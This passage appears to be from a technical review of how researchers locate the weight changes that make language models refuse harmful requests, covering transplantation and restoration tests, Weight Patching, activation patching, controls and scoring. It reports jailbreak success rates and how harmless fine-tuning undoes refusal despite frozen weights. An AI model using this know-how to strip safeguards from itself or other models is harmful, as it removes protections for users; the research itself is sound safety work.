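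In 2024, Jain and colleagues measured this dependence on the input for safety training. They trained a model of about 3 million parameters on artificial instructions, each made of a task and some text to perform it on. Certain combinations counted as unsafe, and safety training taught the model to answer those with a fixed null token, the equivalent of a refusal. They then took the 15 strongest singular directions of the safety update in a late MLP matrix, scaled all the activations to the same length, and computed σₖ(vₖ · x) for different prompts. The values were large for unsafe prompts and close to zero for safe ones.

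Jailbreak prompts hardly activated the update either, even though they also asked for something unsafe. The update had the same norm for every prompt, but whether it produced a refusal depended on the prompt. A measurement of its effect on ordinary harmful requests may therefore not hold for jailbreaks.

Jain and colleagues also scaled the whole update by adding αΔW to the instruction-tuned weights, with α between 0 and 1.5. Setting α to 0 gives the instruction-tuned model, setting it to 1 gives the safety-trained one, and values above 1 extend the change beyond what training produced. As α increased, the activations for safe and unsafe prompts moved further apart. Values above 1 also made models trained by plain imitation of the preferred answers more resistant to jailbreaks, with little loss of performance on safe prompts. These models had the weakest protection to begin with. One type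 of jailbreak succeeded 88.1 per cent of the time against one of them, compared with 31.5 per cent against its DPO counterpart. Raising α above 1 did not bring the same benefit for DPO or for unlearning, which also trains a model away from unwanted answers.

This test supports a causal role for the update as a whole, but it cannot show which part is responsible because it scales every part together. It also shows that a larger multiple of the same change generally has more effect, at least over a moderate range. This result gives no basis for comparing the sizes of two changes that point in different directions.

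The evidence from larger models is less direct. Jain and colleagues found the same growing separation when they compared the pre-trained Llama-2 7B with its chat version. However, Meta had not released the intermediate instruction-tuned model, so the weight change between the two includes both instruction tuning and safety training.

### Updates that serve style, format or another task

Fine-tuning teaches a model the features its examples share, such as tone, length and layout. Some of the largest weight changes may produce those features. Suppose an update makes the model more likely to begin its answers with a plain word instead of a heading. It raises the logits for "I", which opens many refusals, and "Sure" by 2 each. The model's answers now look different, but the refusal margin, which is the difference between the two logits, does not change.

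Sun and colleagues found that different format rules can depend on partly separate sets of weights. They studied six rules, including avoiding commas, adding a title and writing in capitals. For each rule, they selected 2,000 neurons and copied those neurons' fine-tuned weights into the base model. Each set of neurons usually restored its own rule better than the others, although there was some overlap. An update from general instruction tuning therefore contains many changes that each serve one narrow habit, and a researcher studying refusal would have to separate these from the changes that affect refusal.

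In their size map of instruction-tuned models, the MLP blocks, especially the parts related to the gate matrices, changed more on average than the attention blocks. The map for PreSafe, the safety-training method from the previous section, also had its largest relative changes in the MLP gate and up matrices. The two maps use different measures and models, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But many kinds of fine-tuning may move these matrices most, in which case large changes there are weak evidence about refusal. A useful control would be to train the same model on harmless examples of similar length and style, and compare the two maps. Sun and colleagues note that their map is not a test of causation.

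### Outputs that later layers do not use

An update can produce a large output on harmful prompts and still have little effect on refusal, because the rest of the model does not use that output. In the formula above, δ · uₖ is then close to zero.

Normalisation, for example, can cancel a large change. Llama and Qwen models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each block and again before computing the logits. Suppose a change in the last layer doubles the length of the residual vector h without changing its direction. The final rescaling removes the difference, so the logits stay the same. A change of the same size at right angles to h would turn the vector by 45 degrees and could alter the answer completely.

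The structure of an MLP block can also keep a large weight change from having much effect. Each neuron multiplies a value from the gate matrix by a value from the up matrix, and the down matrix writes the product back to the residual stream. If the gate value is near zero on harmful prompts, a large change to the neuron's up weights has almost no effect on the model's output on those prompts. A later change to the gate could make the same up weights matter, and first-order scores don't capture this kind of interaction.

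Because a weight change's effect on refusal also depends on later layers, measuring one matrix alone cannot show whether the change affects refusal. Computing ΔW x on real harmful prompts can confirm that the matrix's output moved, but only running the remaining layers shows whether that movement reaches the margin. Other changes may cancel it before it gets there.

### Effects hidden by a yes-or-no outcome

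The refusal rate counts each answer as either a refusal or not, so it can stay the same even when the margin drops a lot. If the margin in the two-weight example had started at 3 instead of 0.3, the same update would have left it at 2.51. The refusal rate would not have changed, and neither weight would have seemed to matter.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four chat models. They scaled each layer's change to the norm of that layer's weights and counted refusals on 80 harmful prompts by searching the responses for typical refusal phrases. The models stayed about as safe as before up to a certain size of change, then abruptly lost their safety. Peng and colleagues call the range where safety holds a safety basin. General ability, by contrast, declined gradually as the changes grew.

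Performance stays flat partly because of how answers are scored. Chen and colleagues found clear basins when they scored each generated answer as a success or a failure, but a smooth decline when they scored the probabilities that the model gave to answers. They do not think success-or-failure scoring explains all of the flatness. Within the basin, the weight changes often altered the wording of answers without making them wrong, even when the researchers always took the most likely next token.

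Because of the threshold, a small weight change usually doesn't change which prompts the model refuses. The slope of the refusal rate is therefore zero almost everywhere, and every weight's importance would be zero under the first-order formula. The derivation above uses the margin to avoid this problem.

### Distance that comes from the optimizer

How far a weight moves also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes during training. Plain stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, multiplies each gradient of the training loss by a fixed learning rate. Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjust the step for each weight separately. Leaving out some small corrections, the size of an Adam step is

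learning rate × |average recent gradient| / √(average recent squared gradient)

Suppose one weight has a gradient of 1 at every step and another has a gradient of 0.001. With a learning rate of 0.01, SGD moves the first by 0.01 and the second by 0.00001. Adam moves both by 0.01, because it divides each gradient by its own average size. Kingma and Ba point out in *Adam* (2014) that multiplying all the gradients by a constant does not change the step, and that the learning rate approximately limits how far a weight can move in one step. Over 100 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.00001, no weight can move much more than 0.001.

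Under Adam, how far a weight moves depends mostly on how consistently training pushes it in one direction. A weight with a tiny gradient that always has the same sign moves close to the limit, while one with a large gradient that keeps changing sign may end up near where it started. In the example with steady gradients, both weights move equally far, but the one with the larger gradient reduces the training loss a thousand times as much.

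Adam's rescaling does not seem to correct for sensitivity, even though the average squared gradient it uses resembles a diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix. *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) compares Adam with a method that uses the Fisher matrix to adjust its steps, and finds that Adam behaves more like sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) also describes Adam as a soft version of sign descent.

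The choice of optimizer can greatly alter the sizes of weight changes. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW and SGD by using each to train the same models on mathematics and coding with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In Qwen3-8B, AdamW changed about 10 per cent of the weights by more than a small threshold, while SGD changed about 0.01 per cent. The two versions performed almost equally well, with average scores of 55.6 and 55.8 on six benchmarks when answer length was limited, and 69.5 and 70.0 when longer answers were allowed.

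To find the cause, Mukherjee and colleagues also tried optimizers with only one of AdamW's two main features. Adding momentum, which averages recent gradients, to SGD left the changes just as sparse. Adjusting the step size separately for each weight instead made them about as widespread as with AdamW. They conjecture that this adjustment enlarges tiny steps that would otherwise disappear when the computer rounds the weights. Their tasks did not involve refusal. Still, a researcher comparing size maps from two refusal-trained models should first check that both used the same optimizer and learning rate, since those settings alone could cause a difference between the maps.

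## How can one test whether a weight change causes a change in refusal?

To test whether a weight change affects refusal, researchers build a model that differs from an existing one only in that change, and run both on the same prompts. They can remove the change from the fine-tuned model (restoration) or add it to the earlier model (transplantation). The two tests often produce different results, and both can mislead without good controls and careful scoring.

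### Restoration and transplantation

Suppose safety training has taught a model to refuse harmful requests, and a researcher wants to know whether the change in layer 12 was responsible. Restoration has four steps:

1. Run the earlier model and the safety-trained model on the same harmful prompts, and record the average refusal margin m of each.
2. Copy the safety-trained model and set the weights of layer 12 back to their earlier values.
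3. Run the altered copy on the same prompts and record its margin.
4. Discard the copy and repeat with the next layer.

Transplantation follows the same steps, except that the researcher copies the earlier model and gives its layer 12 the safety-trained weights. Dividing each result by the total change in the margin puts both on the same scale. For a component c:

restoration effect = [m(W) − m(W − ΔW_c)] / [m(W) − m(W₀)]

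transplantation effect = [m(W₀ + ΔW_c) − m(W₀)] / [m(W) − m(W₀)]

If safety training raised the margin from −2 to 3, a total change of 5, restoring layer 12 might lower the margin from 3 to 2, which is 20 per cent of the total. Transplanting it might raise the margin from −2 to 1, which is 60 per cent. Both numbers can be correct, because restoration tests whether the model needs a change to keep its new behaviour when it still has all the other changes, while transplantation tests whether the change is enough to produce the behaviour without any of the others.

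The two effects would be equal if every change added a fixed amount to the margin, but they differ when changes interact. For example, layer 10 might learn to detect harmful requests and layer 20 to turn that signal into a refusal, so that the model refuses only if it has both changes. Or each layer might learn to trigger refusals by itself.

| How the two changes work | Restoring one layer | Transplanting one layer |
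|---|---|---|
| Refusal requires both | Refusal disappears | Nothing happens |
| Either one is enough | Nothing happens | Refusal appears |

A researcher who ran only one of the tests would find no cause in one of these rows. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the same asymmetry for activations in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and consider it underrated.

Zong and colleagues first transplanted all the attention matrices or all the MLP matrices, then blocks of four layers. Because they kept only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered, the unaltered partner has a refusal rate of zero. This makes small effects easy to see, but the refusal rates don't apply to harmful prompts in general.

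The choice of partner also matters. The paper describes its safety-trained Llama as fine-tuned from the instruct variant of Llama-3.1-8B, but lists plain Llama-3.1-8B as the partner. If the partner is the pre-trained model, the transplanted weights also contain the changes from instruction tuning.

Testing every combination of seven blocks would take 127 altered models. Zong and colleagues instead used a greedy search. They found the block that added the most refusals, kept it, then tested each remaining block on top of it, and so on. This takes only 28 altered models, but it can miss two blocks that work only as a pair.

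### Removing an update and keeping only that update

The clearest evidence that these tests can disagree comes from image classification. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in five set-ups. In one, training the model to recognise 13 patterns in financial charts raised its accuracy from 13.6 to 98.5 per cent.

The researchers then restored the value and output matrices of the attention blocks to their earlier weights. Accuracy stayed at 98.5 per cent, so these updates seemed to do nothing. But when they kept only these updates and restored everything else, accuracy was 82.2 per cent. The updates that the model could lose at no cost were enough to recover 81 per cent of the improvement. (Keeping only one update is the same as transplanting it into the earlier model.)

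The MLP updates alone recovered 99 per cent of the improvement, and removing them lowered performance by only 1.4 points. Either set of updates could therefore produce most of the gain without the other. The attention updates alone recovered more than a quarter of the improvement in all five set-ups, although the researchers had predicted a quarter at most. The effects of the two sets overlapped less in a harder task, identifying aircraft, where removing the attention updates lowered performance by 6.1 points and keeping only those updates recovered 43 per cent of the gain.

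Accuracy also did not capture the full effect. In the chart model, removing the attention updates lowered the average margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class from 7.6 to 6.1, but accuracy did not change because the model still chose the correct class.

Any large part of the update might recover much of the improvement, so a recovery of 81 per cent is not enough to show that the attention updates are special. For comparison, the researchers kept random sets of weight updates. Each set had as many weights in each layer as the value and output matrices, which is a sixth of the layer's main weights. On the charts, the random sets recovered an average of 55.5 per cent of the improvement in loss, a finer measure than accuracy, while the attention updates recovered 74.5 per cent. The difference of 19 points is the evidence that these particular updates matter, since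 random sets of the same size recovered the rest. Smaller random sets would have exaggerated the difference, because keeping fewer updates usually recovers less.

### Why zeroing a weight is a different test

Some studies ablate a weight by setting it to zero. This removes the weight's entire contribution, including the part from pre-training, whereas restoring the weight to its value before fine-tuning removes only the change from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 2.0 to 2.1, restoring it shifts it by 0.1 and zeroing it shifts it by 2.1. A large effect from zeroing might mean only that the weight already mattered before fine-tuning, perhaps for writing grammatical sentences.

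Zeroing a weight can also miss a causally important change. Suppose fine-tuning weakened refusal by shrinking a weight from 0.1 to 0. Setting the weight to zero has no effect because it is already zero, but restoring it to 0.1 might bring refusal back. "Ablating an update" can be mistaken for setting the weight W to zero, but it means setting the update ΔW to zero, which restores W to its value before fine-tuning.

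The effect of replacing a layer's weights can depend on the replacement values, even when the alternatives are drawn at random from the same distribution. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and then replaced the weights of one layer at a time. When they gave any layer fresh random weights, the network did no better than guessing. When they instead restored the random weights that the layer had at the start of training, only the first layer was very sensitive to the change, and resetting any other layer did little harm. The other layers had presumably adapted to their starting values during training.

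Researchers face a similar choice when they ablate activations, since they can set an activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, warns that zeros put the model in a state outside its normal range. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) repeated its tests of attention heads with zeros instead of averages and got more variable results. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping only one comparison group of heads preserved 70 per cent of the accuracy, yet zeroing that group lowered accuracy by only 6 per cent. The paper suggests that results like the 70 per cent can come from redundancy or from removing other heads that were interfering.

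### Weight Patching

Weight Patching, a method from Sun and colleagues, transplants the weights of a single attention head or MLP neuron from a fine-tuned model into the earlier model. It then measures how much of a learned behaviour the earlier model shows.

A component's slice is the set of its weights that are copied together. For an MLP neuron, the slice is one column of the gate matrix, one column of the up matrix and one row of the down matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, these 12,288 weights control when the neuron activates and what it writes to the residual stream. For an attention head, the slice contains only the head's parts of the query and output matrices, because in many models several heads share the same key and value weights, and copying those would alter the other heads.

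Sun and colleagues tested the method on instruction following, not refusal. Whether a model follows an instruction such as "write only in capitals" depends on the whole answer, so they looked for an internal sign of it. They averaged the difference in activations between prompts with the instruction and the same prompts without it, which gave them a direction v. The score F is the similarity between v and the model's activation at a chosen layer. The gap G is the difference in F between the fine-tuned and the earlier model on the same prompt, and the recovery score for a component c is

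recovery(c) = average over prompts of [F(earlier model with c's new weights) − F(earlier model)] / G

If F is 0.2 in the earlier model and 0.7 in the fine-tuned one, the gap is 0.5. A neuron that raises F from 0.2 to 0.3 has a recovery score of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A score of 1 means the component closes the whole gap, and a negative score means it widens the gap. A few prompts with very small gaps can dominate the average, so one should check for them. If the gap is 0.01, for example, a rise of 0.05 gives a score of 5.

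The gradient scores described in the previous section are a first-order estimate of this recovery score, divided by the same gap. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the exact test of all neurons took about 20 days, while computing the gradient scores took 28 seconds. Because the gradient scores missed about half of the top neurons in that model, Sun and colleagues use them only to choose candidates and rely on exact transplantation for causal claims.

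To apply Weight Patching to refusal, one would need a different score, such as the refusal margin, and would have to check the shortcut again. The method depends heavily on a good score. Sun and colleagues used only six format rules from a larger benchmark because the direction v was too weak to be reliable for the others.

### What activation patching can and cannot locate

Activation patching copies a component's output, rather than its weights, from one run into another. It shows where a signal takes effect, but not which weights produced it.

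Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two and raises the score of "Prize". Copying the neuron's activation from this run into a run on random words makes the model predict "Prize". The test succeeds without the head because the copied activation already contains the result of the head's computation.

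Activation patching can identify a layer as important even though fine-tuning did not change its weights. Suppose training on harmless data damages refusal by changing only layer 10. Copying the original model's activations into the fine-tuned model at layer 20 will bring refusal back, although the weights of layer 20 are identical in both models. Restoring those weights would therefore have no effect.

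Sun and colleagues compared activation patching with Weight Patching on the instruction to write in capitals. Activation patching mainly found attention heads in the middle layers, while Weight Patching found more neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of those attention heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring the heads alone recovered little of the behaviour. Disabling the early neurons reduced performance further, and restoring them recovered much more of the behaviour. The researchers conclude that the early neurons probably create the signal and the middle heads collect it and pass it on.

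To support this, they traced which neurons feed the 20 most important heads. In the smallest model, these neurons overlapped with those that Weight Patching had found by an average of 35 per cent across the heads and the six rules. The overlap makes their account plausible but leaves many neurons unexplained.

Activation patching needs its own controls. Lee and colleagues copied a model's activations back into the same model, which should change nothing. They also patched in the original model's activations from an unrelated harmless prompt, and refusal stayed close to zero. The second check makes it unlikely that the original model's activations restore refusal regardless of their content.

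### Matryoshka attribution

Testing components one at a time doesn't show which ten matter most as a group. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) tries to address this by learning an order in which to add components, so that the first k do as well as possible for every k. The resulting sets are nested, like the Russian dolls in the title.

Each component i has a score sᵢ, which starts at zero. A training step then goes as follows:

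1. Pick a random set size k.
2. Turn the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
3. Build a blended model in which each component has the weights W₀ + αᵢΔW, where αᵢ is its mask value.
4. Measure how well the blended model shows the behaviour under study, and adjust the scores to improve it.

The mask values are αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c), where σ is the logistic function, sᵢ is the component's score, and c is a number chosen so that the mask values add up to k. Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −1. For k = 1 their mask values are 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10, and for k = 2 they are 0.93, 0.66 and 0.41. A larger k raises every value and leaves their order unchanged. After training, one can therefore apply the full changes of the top k components for any k, and the top 10 will contain the top 5.

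Because the method picks a new set size at each step, a single training run covers all sizes. Older methods, which learn a mask for one size at a time, needed about 50 times as much compute to cover a range of sizes. The method's first step amounts to multiplying weight changes by gradients, as in the first-order estimate, and later steps can correct for interactions that this estimate misses.

Arora and colleagues first tested the method on activations, using tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for locating important components, while the next-best method scored 1.95. They then applied it to weight changes, including those behind refusal.

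Requiring the sets to be nested can rule out the best set of a given size, because the best small set is not always part of the best larger one. Suppose component C recovers 40 per cent of a behaviour by itself, while A and B recover all of it together and none of it separately. The best single component is C and the best pair is A and B, so no single ordering of components can produce both.

### Controls

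Any large enough edit to a model is likely to change its answers. A causal test therefore needs to compare the weight change with edits of similar size that have no special connection to refusal.

A random control set can match a candidate set in the number of weights or in the norm of their changes, and matching one may not match the other. Suppose the candidate set contains 1,000 weights that each moved by 0.01. If the weights in the random set each moved by 0.001, 1,000 of them would have only a tenth of the candidate set's norm, and it would take 100,000 to match it. If the candidate set affects refusal more than the random set of 1,000, that might be only because its weights moved further. If it affects refusal more than the random set of 100,000, the amount of movement is not the whole explanation. Running both controls is therefore much more informative than running one. The CLIP study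 matched the number of weights in each layer but let the norms vary.

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) shows how to match norms, though in activations rather than weights. In 72 cases, it moved a model's activations towards those of a clean run, using a step of the same norm at each of six layers. The average margin improved by 0.023 at layer 40 and by 0.465 at layer 54. Because the steps had the same norm, their size cannot explain this 20-fold difference.

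Lee and colleagues tried to repair damaged models by removing the two largest singular directions of the update. This worked far better than removing two random directions, but they point out that they did not match the energy removed, so the comparison cannot show that those particular directions matter. They did match magnitudes when they tested a repair that projects the update onto directions related to safety. After ordinary harmful training, this repair worked better than shrinking the update. After training designed to defeat such repairs, shrinking worked just as well, so the choice of directions gave no advantage.

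Other controls guard against different mistakes:

- Harmless prompts show whether an edit caused over-refusal.
- Tests of general ability show whether the edit broke the model. The fluency check that Lee and colleagues apply to refusals can miss an endless repetition of a refusal phrase. They found 1,273 such broken answers among 28,417 counted refusals.
- Several training seeds show whether a result depends on chance events in training, such as the order of the examples. With three seeds, one repair by Lee and colleagues brought refusal back to anywhere between 26 and 66 per cent.
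- Held-out prompts, which play no part in choosing the components, show whether the choice was partly luck. If a model refuses half of all harmful prompts, its measured rate on a sample of 30 will typically be off by about 9 points. The best of 224 components on such a sample will usually look better than it is.

Zong and colleagues checked their main results on separate, larger sets of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

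### How scoring changes the result

Lee and colleagues used a refusal classifier and a safety judge, which disagreed on more than 10% of responses, usually because an answer was safe but contained no recognisable refusal.

Whether a weight change appears to matter can depend on whether the test measures explicit refusals or harmful content. In the freezing experiments with a hundred harmful examples, refusals stayed close to zero, but the safety judge found fewer unsafe answers in all six models. In OLMo-2-13B, an open model, freezing reduced the share of unsafe answers from 89–95 per cent to 23–63 per cent, depending on the seed. Across the six models, the share of safe answers without a recognisable refusal rose from 7 to 30 per cent.

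Safety judges are also unsuitable for measuring over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that refusing a harmless request is a safe response, so the judge correctly labels it safe.

A refusal classifier may work well on one kind of prompt and poorly on another. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), one judge was 98 per cent accurate on a balanced set of 120 refusals and compliant answers. On harmless prompts, its agreement with human labels was only 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A judge written for harmless prompts reached 0.81. Phrase matching is cruder but often usable. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90 per cent of answers to a mix of unsafe and similar-looking harmless prompts, compared with 96.3 per cent for a trained classifier.

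Some answers need an explicit rule for whether they count as refusals. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the harmful content as compliance. It counts an answer that stays on topic but leaves out the usable details as a refusal, even if it contains no refusal phrase. Other rules would be reasonable, but a study has to apply the same rules to every altered model.

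It is best to report the margin alongside scores for whole answers. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, the steps were too small to change the number of corrected answers significantly, but the margins differed clearly between layers.

### A protocol for comparing size with causal importance

The following protocol compares the two rankings for a model whose refusals became weaker after harmless fine-tuning. The components are the 224 main matrices of Llama-3.1-8B.

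1. Fix the two sets of weights, the components and the refusal margin in advance. Decide how to treat the remaining weights, such as biases, and apply the same rule in every test.
2. Rank the matrices by at least two measures of size, such as the Frobenius norm and the relative norm.
3. Divide the harmful prompts into a search set and a test set, and prepare a set of harmless prompts.
4. On the search set, measure the restoration effect and the transplantation effect of each matrix. This takes 448 altered models. With too many components for exact tests, use the first-order estimate to choose candidates, and add a random sample of low-ranked components to see what it misses.
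5. Compare each size ranking with each causal ranking. Report the rank correlation and the overlap between the top 20 of each list. Two unrelated rankings would share about 1.8 of their top 20 by chance.
6. On the test set, restore the top 20 matrices by size as a group, then the top 20 by causal effect. Compare both with random groups of 20 and with random groups of similar norm. The norm-matched groups may need more than 20 matrices, since the largest changes are in the group they have to match.
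7. Score the answers with both a refusal classifier and a safety judge, and check over-refusal and general ability.
8. Repeat the comparison on models trained with other seeds.

Step 6 is necessary because testing changes one at a time may not predict their combined effect. Zhang and colleagues found that they could reset many layers of an image classifier one at a time with little loss of performance, but the classifier performed poorly when they reset all of those layers together.

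If the group with the largest changes restores about as much refusal as the group with the largest causal effects, size was a good guide to causal importance for that pair of models. If the largest-change group does no better than random groups of similar norm, its effect may come from how much of the update it contains. Low overlap in step 5 is compatible with either result, because two different groups of matrices can each be enough to restore refusal.

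## Which weight changes have these tests found to control refusal?

Tests on open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters suggest that changes to the MLP weights can account for much of a model's refusal, and so can changes to about 1 per cent of the weights. The decisive layers were near the start of the model in some studies, in the middle in others and at the very end in others. These results differ partly because some studies tested weight changes, while others tested whole weights or activations.

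### MLP weights against attention weights

The most direct evidence comes from transplants by Zong and colleagues, who used a Qwen pair, with RealSafe-R1-7B as the donor, and a Llama pair. The table gives the number of refusals out of 30 harmful prompts on each of three benchmarks, in the order TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench. The rows for half the layers include both attention and MLP weights.

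| Weights copied | Qwen pair | Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP weights | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| All attention weights | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| First half of the layers | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |

MLP weights transferred far more refusal than attention weights in both pairs. Zong and colleagues repeated the test on the Qwen pair with 100 new harmful prompts, and the MLP weights produced 61 refusals and the attention weights produced 8. They did not run this larger test on the Llama pair.

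The MLP matrices hold about seven times as many weights as the attention matrices in the Qwen models and about four times as many in the Llama models, which makes the comparison less one-sided. In the Qwen models, four layers contain almost exactly as many MLP weights as all 28 layers contain attention weights. Copying the MLP weights of one four-layer block at a time produced between 4 and 13 refusals on the 100 prompts, so the 8 refusals from copying attention weights are about what one would expect from a set of that size. Most of the refusal that can be transferred seems to lie in the MLP weights, but these results give little reason to think that an MLP weight typically matters more than an attention weight.

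The donor had refused all 100 prompts and its partner none, so on at least 31 prompts neither the MLP weights nor the attention weights alone reproduced the donor's refusal. Those refusals depended on both sets of changes, or on changes elsewhere, such as in the token embeddings.

### Layers 8 to 11

Zong and colleagues ran one greedy search over the MLP blocks for each pair and benchmark. All six searches picked layers 8 to 11 first, as the strongest single block. The researchers take this as a sign that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network.

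Layers 8 to 11 had only a tiny lead each time. On TwinPrompt and AdvBench, they produced one more refusal out of 30 than the next-best block in both pairs. On SGXSTest, five blocks tied at 3 refusals in the Qwen pair, and all eight tied at zero in the Llama pair. Zong and colleagues broke ties by counting answers that were safe without being refusals. In the larger test on the Qwen pair, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals out of 100, layers 20 to 23 produced 11, and layers 4 to 7 produced 8. A count of 13 is typically off by about 3, so new prompts could easily change the order of the first two.

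The same block came first six times, which is still some evidence, but weaker than six independent results because the three searches in each pair used the same weights. The results for half the model also make it harder to attribute refusal to the middle layers. In the larger test on the Qwen pair, the second half of the layers produced 44 refusals and the first half 24, even though layers 8 to 11 are in the first half. In the Llama pair, the first half accounted for nearly all of the effect. Layers 8 to 11 may be the strongest single block in the Qwen pair, but most of the refusal there depends on other layers.

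### Why adding safety-trained weights can lower refusal

In five of the six searches, adding another safety-trained block lowered the number of refusals at some point. The largest drop was on TwinPrompt in the Qwen pair, from 24 refusals with six blocks to 19 with all seven. On SGXSTest in the Llama pair, adding a seventh block lowered the count from 8 to 4. The other drops were of one refusal each and could be chance, since the models picked their words with some randomness. With 100 prompts, the count for the Qwen pair fell from 64 with six blocks to 61 with seven.

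Single layers show a similar pattern. In the Qwen pair, copying the MLP weights of layer 8 alone produced 3, 5 and 6 refusals on the three benchmarks. Also copying layer 9's MLP weights lowered all three counts, to 2, 3 and 2, though these counts are small.

One plausible reason is that training adjusted all the weights together. A block's changes may work properly only alongside changes to attention or to other layers, which the hybrid model lacks. If so, a block that lowers refusal in a hybrid may not lower it in the fully trained model. The relevant test would be to restore the block's old weights in the fully trained model.

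More refusals of harmful prompts also came with more over-refusal. For the Qwen pair, Zong and colleagues assembled 100 harmless prompts that the donor refused and its partner answered. Copying all the MLP weights transferred 33 of these refusals, copying the attention weights transferred 2, and copying layers 8 to 11 transferred 1. The MLP changes therefore transferred both wanted and unwanted refusals, but the counts are not general rates of over-refusal, because the prompts were selected for the two models' different responses. In the search on TwinPrompt, however, the best six blocks produced more refusals of harmful prompts than the full set (24 against 19) and fewer of harmless ones (9 against 11).

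### A small share of the weights

Arora and colleagues applied Matryoshka attribution to the weight changes between the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of two Llama models. Changes to about 1 per cent of the weights accounted for refusal in the 8-billion-parameter model, and about 2 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter model. Without those changes, general ability stayed nearly the same, so the method had separated refusal from most of the other things the models learned in instruction tuning.

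One per cent of this model is about 80 million weights, more than any single MLP matrix contains. The figure counts weights and does not measure how far they moved, so it does not show whether ranking weights by the size of their change would find the selected ones. If each selected weight had moved as far as a typical weight, the selection would account for 1 per cent of the update energy and the ranking would miss it. If each had moved ten times as far as the others, the selection would account for about half of the energy and the ranking would find many of its weights.

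The appendix compares each part of the model's share of the selected weights with its share of all weights. In the larger model, the second quarter of the layers (layers 8 to 15) and the value weights in the attention blocks were heavily overrepresented, while the selection included almost no token embeddings. The overrepresentation of value weights is compatible with the large effect of MLP transplants. Value matrices hold under 2 per cent of the model's weights, so even at five times their expected share, most of the selected weights would be elsewhere. In the smaller model, the selected weights were spread fairly evenly, with slightly fewer than expected in the early layers.

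Which changes are selected also depends on the ranking method. Arora and colleagues used a gradient-based ranking to choose a different set of 1 per cent in the larger model. That set also affected refusal, but leaving out its changes damaged the model's ability to follow instructions much more than leaving out the first set did.

### Important weights are not the same as important changes

The idea that a few per cent of a model's weights control refusal is older than these tests. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied two Llama-2 chat models. They wanted to find weights that matter for safety but not for general usefulness, which they call utility. Their main score for a weight w is

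importance = average of |w × slope of the loss with respect to w|

Each weight's score estimates how much the loss would change if that weight were zero. The loss is high when the model assigns low probability to the example answers. Wei and colleagues computed a safety score on harmful requests paired with refusals and a utility score on ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. They then selected the weights with high safety scores, excluding any that also had high utility scores.

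The subtraction mattered because many weights scored highly on both sets of examples. About 3 per cent of the weights remained, and they affected the models' safety much more than their general ability.

Wei and colleagues also looked for output directions that matter for safety. They split each matrix's output into directions ranked by strength, once for the safety examples and once for the utility examples, and kept the part of the safety directions at right angles to the utility ones. This left fewer than 100 of 4,096 directions, about 2.5 per cent.

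Neither the 3 per cent from Wei and colleagues nor the 1 per cent from Arora and colleagues describes weight changes. A weight can score highly because refusals depend on what pre-training stored in it, even if safety training never changed it. The two figures measure different things, so their similarity does not mean that one study replicated the other.

The 3 per cent figure also gives little information about depth, because Wei and colleagues picked the highest-scoring weights within each row of each matrix, so every row contributed the same share before the subtraction. The overlap between the safety and utility lists could still vary, and they found less of it in MLP matrices than in attention matrices.

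Freezing the weights with the highest safety scores gave little protection against later fine-tuning. The model complied with 94 per cent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and with 89 per cent when about two thirds of all weights, those with the highest scores, were frozen. Freezing made more difference with only ten examples, lowering the rate from 53 to 23 per cent. Fine-tuning could evidently undo refusal by changing only the other weights.

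### Do different methods select the same weights?

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared several ways of ranking the rows of a model's weight matrices. Each row produces one number in its matrix's output. To test each ranking, they set the rows it selected to zero and measured the effect.

The first experiment tested whether each method could find rows that a model does not need for predicting ordinary text. Ranking rows by the average size of their weights or by how strongly they activate did poorly, even though the activation ranking was almost identical with 8 or 128 text samples. Zeroing the 30 per cent of rows ranked least important in Llama-3.1-8B gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of about 140,000 with the activation ranking and below 1,000 with two methods that estimate each row's effect on the output. Repeatability therefore does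 not show that a ranking is correct, and the same applies to maps of weight changes.

The second test concerned refusal. Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that push a model towards complying with harmful requests but not with similar harmless ones, so that zeroing them should add refusals. They used two scoring methods:

- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the refusal margin and passes credit for it backwards through the model.
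- Integrated gradients (IG) averages the slope of the margin along a path between two states of the model.

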